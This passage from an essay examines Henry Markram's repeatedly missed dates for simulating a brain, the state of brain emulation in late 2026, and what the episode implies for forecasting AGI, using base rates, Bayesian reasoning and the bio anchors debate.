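Markram told Mackenzie that his public statements were "intended to be more vision statements", that the grants set out different and more specific goals, and that he should have done more to counter media hype. The project's review process partly supports his account. The project worked to a four-year roadmap with scientific milestones, and outside experts reviewed its progress for the Swiss government, which kept renewing the funding (Blue Brain Project 2022). It could therefore satisfy its reviewers and still miss the date Markram gave the public. Koch, one of the reviewers, told Hutton in 2019 that the team was beginning to master the technological challenge but that making the simulation authentic would be harder.

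The ten-year date in the headline of Fildes's BBC article, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, came from what Markram had said on stage. He also complained in Bern that he had never claimed the Human Brain Project would replace animal experiments. But the transcript of his TED talk shows that his second reason for building a model was that "we cannot keep doing animal experimentation forever", so reporters had some excuse for thinking the project would replace them.

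Muller told Hutton that Markram "did say if you give me enough money". Hutton replied that he could not recall any mention of money in the talk. Markram set no funding condition in the talk, but he did in an interview with Kushner seven months later.

The best evidence for a more modest aim is Markram's interview with Science, *Blue Brain founder responds to critics, clarifies his goals* (Miller and Markram, 2011). In a passage that Frégnac quotes, he said, "We're building a facility to build brain models". He compared it to a telescope or a hospital MRI machine that scientists would book for half a day, and warned that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. This describes what Blue Brain eventually delivered better than anything in the TED talk. But he gave the interview two years after the talk, and in it he set another date. According to MBF Bioscience's *Dr. Henry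 Markram Talks About the Blue Brain Project in Science*, he expected "a first draft of a unified model of the human brain" in ten years, and added that such a model would account for what was known without being complete.

Markram seems to have set the date partly to motivate people. He told Mackenzie that a timeline forces people to examine what a goal will take, and he told Hutton, "You have to put an urgency onto something". His wife Kamila said in the film that his son Kai's autism had given the work its urgency. The date was still a forecast, because Markram told an audience that "we can do it" by then. He also repeated it in private. When Hutton asked during an early visit what kept him going, Markram said that he wanted to see the brain built in ten years, and added, "It's going to be built".

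### The sequence of deadlines

The table lists the main dates that Markram and the project gave, in the order in which they gave them.

| Stated | Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008, to Lehrer | Whole rat brain | 2010 | Missed |
| November 2008, IBM brochure | Functional human brain model | 2015 | Missed |
| July 2009, TED talk | Human brain | 2019 | Missed |
| February 2010, to Kushner | Whole rat brain | 2013 | Missed |
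| February 2010, to Kushner | Human brain, if funded | 2020 | Missed |
| November 2011, to Science | First draft of a human brain model | 2021 | Missed |
| June 2012, chart with Markram's article | Complete rodent brain | 2014 | Missed |
| June 2012, same chart | Complete human brain | 2023 | Missed |
| About 2014, to Hutton | Detailed mouse brain | 2018 | Missed |
| 2020, to Mackenzie | First draft of a whole mouse brain | 2024–2028 | Not published when the project closed in 2024 |
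| By 2021, reported by Frégnac | Revised end-point for Blue Brain | 2050 | Project closed first |

From 2009 to 2012, Markram kept predicting a simulated human brain in ten or eleven years and a simulated rodent brain usually in two to four. The rodent predictions were more useful to observers because they could be checked sooner. Markram had told Kushner that the rat would provide most of the stepping stones to the cat, primate and human models, so when no simulated rat brain appeared in 2013 or 2014, the human date was already in serious doubt. Markram remained confident. Around the time of the open letter, he told Hutton that people who doubted a detailed mouse brain was possible in four years had "their heads in the sand", and that the human brain was "going to be the same".

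The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without the model it had set out to build. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Frégnac said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

Near the end of *In Silico*, Markram and several colleagues discuss which year to name. One of them thinks 2050 is too far away, Markram says 2030 is "just around the corner", and somebody offers 2040 as a compromise. It is unclear what they expected to have finished by then. In Film Platform's transcript, Markram argues for 2050 by saying it "makes people think beyond the boundaries", and nobody mentions how long the remaining work would take.

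## What the missed forecast implies for brain emulation and AGI timelines

Blue Brain's revised end date of 2050 is just after the year when the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the "singularity", when he says AI will surpass all human intelligence combined. Frégnac notes how close the dates are, and thinks Markram's ten-year forecast created an urgency "remarkably similar" to that of Kurzweil's prophecy. He also recalls the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in which four founders of AI research said they expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months. Hutton draws a similar parallel in *In Silico* by cutting Markram's promise together with Kurzweil and Claude Shannon, one of the four founders.

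If the parallel holds, people should be more sceptical of other confident forecasts, including those for AGI. Neither Frégnac nor most people who cite the episode estimate how much more sceptical.

### How people have used the episode

Journalists have mostly treated the missed forecast as a story about hype. On the tenth anniversary of the talk, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* said "He did not succeed", but allowed that it might be churlish to single out one failed prediction when science has so many. Futurism's *This Attempt to Simulate the Human Brain Fell Amazingly Flat* called the Human Brain Project "a classic warning tale against scientific hype". Mind Matters' *Why did the Human Brain Project Crash and Burn?* (2020), published on a site sceptical of AI, concluded "It was fiction" after quoting the line about the hologram.

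Futurism and Mind Matters link the 2009 promise to the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, so anyone counting failed forecasts from press coverage could easily count Markram's promise twice.

Before the deadline, some people used Markram's dates as evidence that simulated brains might come soon. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application that helped users estimate their own probabilities for when strong AI would arrive. For one question, users estimated when people would understand the brain well enough to build human-level AI modelled on it, and they could load a probability curve based on an expert's claim. One of these claims was Markram's 2008 remark to Lehrer, summarized in the tool as meaning that a simulation of the entire human brain could exist by 2018. Markram's date thus entered a formal model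 of AI timelines as a reason to expect AI early, and the model's builders presented it weeks before the TED talk.

Other early readers disagreed about the date. *Bold Predictions on Artificial Brains*, published on the longevity site Fight Aging!, called the claims "probably not completely out of line", given massive funding and a large research community. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski quoted the ten-year claim in a 2010 Scientific American article. John Horgan replied, also in Scientific American, that Sejnowski's own account of Markram's and Modha's simulations showed how implausible it was to expect artificial brains soon.

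None of these writers used the miss to calculate a formal base rate. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on which forecasts it includes.

### A small reference class

The table lists dated forecasts about simulating brains. It includes pessimistic forecasts because a list of promises alone would leave out the people who were right.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
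| Izhikevich, after his 2005 run: no real-time simulation of a human-sized brain before 2016 | 2016 | Correct |
| Markram, 2009: simulated human brain | 2019 | Missed |
| Martin, 2012: Blue Brain's level of detail for no more than a few rodent brain regions | 2022 | Roughly correct |
| Human Brain Project, 2013: working model of the human brain | 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005: simulations from brain scans that people accept as real people | 2029 | Open |
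| Koch, filmed around 2019: 2030 not implausible | 2030 | Open |

Two of the four forecasts with known outcomes were right, and both set a limit on how fast the work could go. Markram was behind the two misses, which were promises of a result by a certain date. Koch's remark may never be clearly proved right or wrong, because a date can be plausible even if it passes without a result.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough way to turn such a record into a probability. If *s* out of *n* past forecasts came true, the chance that the next one will is

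(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 2 chance of success when there is no track record. One failure lowers that to 1 in 3, two failures to 1 in 4, and ten failures out of ten to 1 in 12. Based on the TED forecast alone, the next promise of a simulated brain would have a 1 in 3 chance, which is probably too generous for a project this difficult. The rule uses no information about the project itself, so with only one case the estimate comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption.

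Markram and his project missed at least nine deadlines between 2010 and 2023. If nine misses counted as separate trials, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next such forecast a 1 in 11 chance of success. But the rule assumes that the trials are independent, and these deadlines all relied on the same expectations about data and computers, so they are closer to one repeated forecast than to nine separate ones.

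Choosing cases because they are famous causes a larger error. Suppose scientists made 40 ambitious forecasts and 10 came true. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one an 11 in 42 chance of coming true, or about 26 percent. A writer who remembers only ten notorious failures gets 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. Markram's forecast is well known partly because he made it on a stage, with a round number and a joke about a hologram, and then missed it.

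The score also depends on how detailed a simulation must be to qualify. In 2012 IBM ran a simulation with 530 billion simplified neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. If neuron count were the standard, Markram's forecast would have come true seven years early, and Laplace's rule would give the next forecast a 2 in 3 chance of success instead of 1 in 3. Markram rejected that standard, so the lower figure is the fair one for his claim. Anyone forecasting a new date for brain emulation would first need to specify the level of detail.

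### Where emulation stood in late 2026

By late 2026 researchers could run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody had emulated even a fly's brain. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran the simulation closest in size to a whole human brain. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team simulated about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons, using 14,000 graphics processors and running at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. According to Futurism, a team in Germany showed that the supercomputer JUPITER could run a network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

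In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, built with the Allen Institute and run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. The Allen Institute says that it computes the voltage in many compartments of each neuron, as Blue Brain's models did, and simulates the cortex at rest. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, thought simulations on the scale of a monkey brain were now technically "within reach", but said researchers would need much more experimental data and model building to make them biologically realistic, GeekWire reported.

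Fruit flies offer the best chance of an early emulation because researchers have mapped their wiring. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons, almost exactly as many as Blue Brain's virtual slice of rat cortex. Blue Brain had simulated detailed neurons with predicted wiring, whereas Shiu's team used a real fly's wiring and point neurons that all had the same settings. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a single constant, fitted by trial and error, converted the number of synapses between two neurons into a connection strength. The model reproduced the activity behind feeding and grooming, but according to Schons, the team silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response.

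In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and released a video of a fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

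1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar or dust, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model computes how activity spreads.
3. A few output neurons set commands such as "turn", "walk forward" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers, which the engineers trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements, and the new position changes what the fly senses.

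A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon used only a handful. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects movement. The simulated fly cannot learn, its visual input has little effect on its behavior, and the model largely leaves out internal states such as hunger.

Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm connectome of about 300 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained it to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can drive a fly's legs, then realistic walking in a video like Eon's is poor evidence that a model has captured the fly's brain. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia campus said it was unclear whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network. Shiu,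 who now works at Eon, agreed that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The same thing happened on a larger scale in September 2026, when *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a new connectome by Janelia, Google and their partners. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Within days people had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded, "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of one had trained it so heavily on a single music track that it could not play others and hardly used its visual input.

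Behaviour is therefore a weaker test than Markram and Hutton assumed when they talked about robots and mazes. A behavioural test needs a control, such as a scrambled or foreign connectome that gets the same training and should fail.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that two of the field's main problems are that it lacks standard evaluation criteria and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They also report progress since 2008. Researchers can now record about a hundred times as much data from living neurons, and the cost of mapping a neuron's connections has dropped from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But no method has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings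 of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half of its neurons, for a few minutes.

Schons uses this work to forecast an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human one could come 20 to 50 years later than that. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because tissue takes time to prepare and image however fast the software becomes.

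Schons's forecast is better than Markram's because he states what must happen first, gives a cost and a margin of error, and names an early milestone that outsiders can check by the mid-2030s. But the margin is so wide that almost nothing except a failure at the first stage would prove the forecast wrong. He bases the early dates on conversations with experts and guesses from technological trends, so they could reflect some of the same optimism as Markram's.

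Stanford University has chosen a different goal for its Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026. The project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). An AI model will learn from these recordings to predict how a brain responds to sights, sounds and tasks. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says the team will check the predictions against simpler models, other laboratories' data and conditions left out of the training. The scanners resolve details of about a millimetre, which is too coarse for copying individual cells, so the project could meet all of its goals without bringing an emulation much closer.

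### Whether the lesson carries over to AGI

People who forecast AGI face some of the same pressures Markram did. He was an accomplished scientist who knew his project better than anyone, yet his forecast was wrong. AI researchers have made similar errors. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Company leaders now give dates while raising very large sums, which fits what Frégnac calls an "economy of promises", in which the promise itself justifies the investment.

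AGI has no agreed test either, so a company could choose a convenient definition and announce success, much as Blue Brain redefined its mission when it closed. Nobody knows how hard the remaining problems in AGI are, and Markram was misled about the difficulty of his own by his early success with the column.

These are good reasons to discount a leader's predicted date, but they do not show that AGI is far off. Blue Brain failed for reasons specific to copying a brain. The measurements it lacked required work on living or dead tissue, while developers could train language models on existing text. Schons, who wants to see brains emulated, compares these models with aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

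AI progress is also much easier to observe. Developers and independent testers measure new models every few weeks on work that people do. By late 2026 AI systems could often complete software jobs that take a skilled person a day or longer. They were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Sceptics can argue about what AI still lacks, but when Markram's deadline passed in 2019, he had no simulation that did any of a human brain's work.

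Bayes' rule shows how much the miss should matter. The odds that AGI is near rather than far change by the ratio

P(Blue Brain misses, if AGI is near) ÷ P(Blue Brain misses, if AGI is far).

Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent probability that AGI is near, and thinks Blue Brain had a 95 percent chance of missing its forecast if AGI is near and a 97 percent chance if it is far. The ratio of those two chances is 0.98, so the miss lowers the probability that AGI is near from 50 to 49.5 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but any two chances that close together would change the probability only slightly.

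The miss would have mattered more to someone who believed in 2009 that AGI would have to come through brain emulation. Such a person might have given Blue Brain a 60 percent chance of missing if AGI was near and a 97 percent chance if it was not. The miss would then have lowered their probability that AGI was near from 50 percent to 38 percent. How much the miss should change AGI timelines therefore depends on whether AGI requires copying the brain, which the success of trained systems has made hard to believe.

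The same arithmetic gives a much larger change in how much to trust project leaders' dates. Suppose reliable leaders miss 20 percent of their deadlines and unreliable ones miss 90 percent. A single miss then raises the probability that a leader is unreliable from 50 to 82 percent. Someone who ignores such dates still has to estimate when AGI will arrive from other evidence, which may point to an earlier or later year.

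### Dating AGI by comparison with the brain

In the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues separately against forecasts that use the brain only as a measure of computing power. His first example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 from studies of the retina that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

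In Yudkowsky's explanation, the date of AGI depends on three things: the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge about how to build intelligence, and the amount of computing that AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec had figures only for the first, which people can plot on a graph, and ignorance of either of the others was enough to ruin the forecast.

The best-known later attempt erred in the opposite direction, predicting too late a date. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra combined several brain-based estimates of the computing power needed for AGI with forecasts of how fast computing power would grow, and got a date around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from 2026, calls that date no longer plausible but defends much of the method. Cotra was roughly right about the growth in spending on computers and the fall in their price.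 Her main mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

The review estimates the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Closing it would take about 22 years from 2020 at 3.6-fold annual growth, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold. In a fuller version of the model, using the higher rate moves the projected date from 2043 to 2030.

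Astral Codex Ten takes this as a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because the forecast looks good once one number is corrected and the paradigm change he expected has not happened. The answer is only partial because the wrong number belongs to the second of his three factors, the growth of knowledge. The review also grants that he was right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did.

Yudkowsky's argument also applies to Markram's forecast. Markram had a trend for computing power but no comparable trend for knowledge of the brain, and he did not know how much detail a simulation would need. He assumed that researchers would quickly gain the missing knowledge, and his date was too early. Cotra's date, for which she assumed slow progress in algorithms, now looks about twenty years too late.
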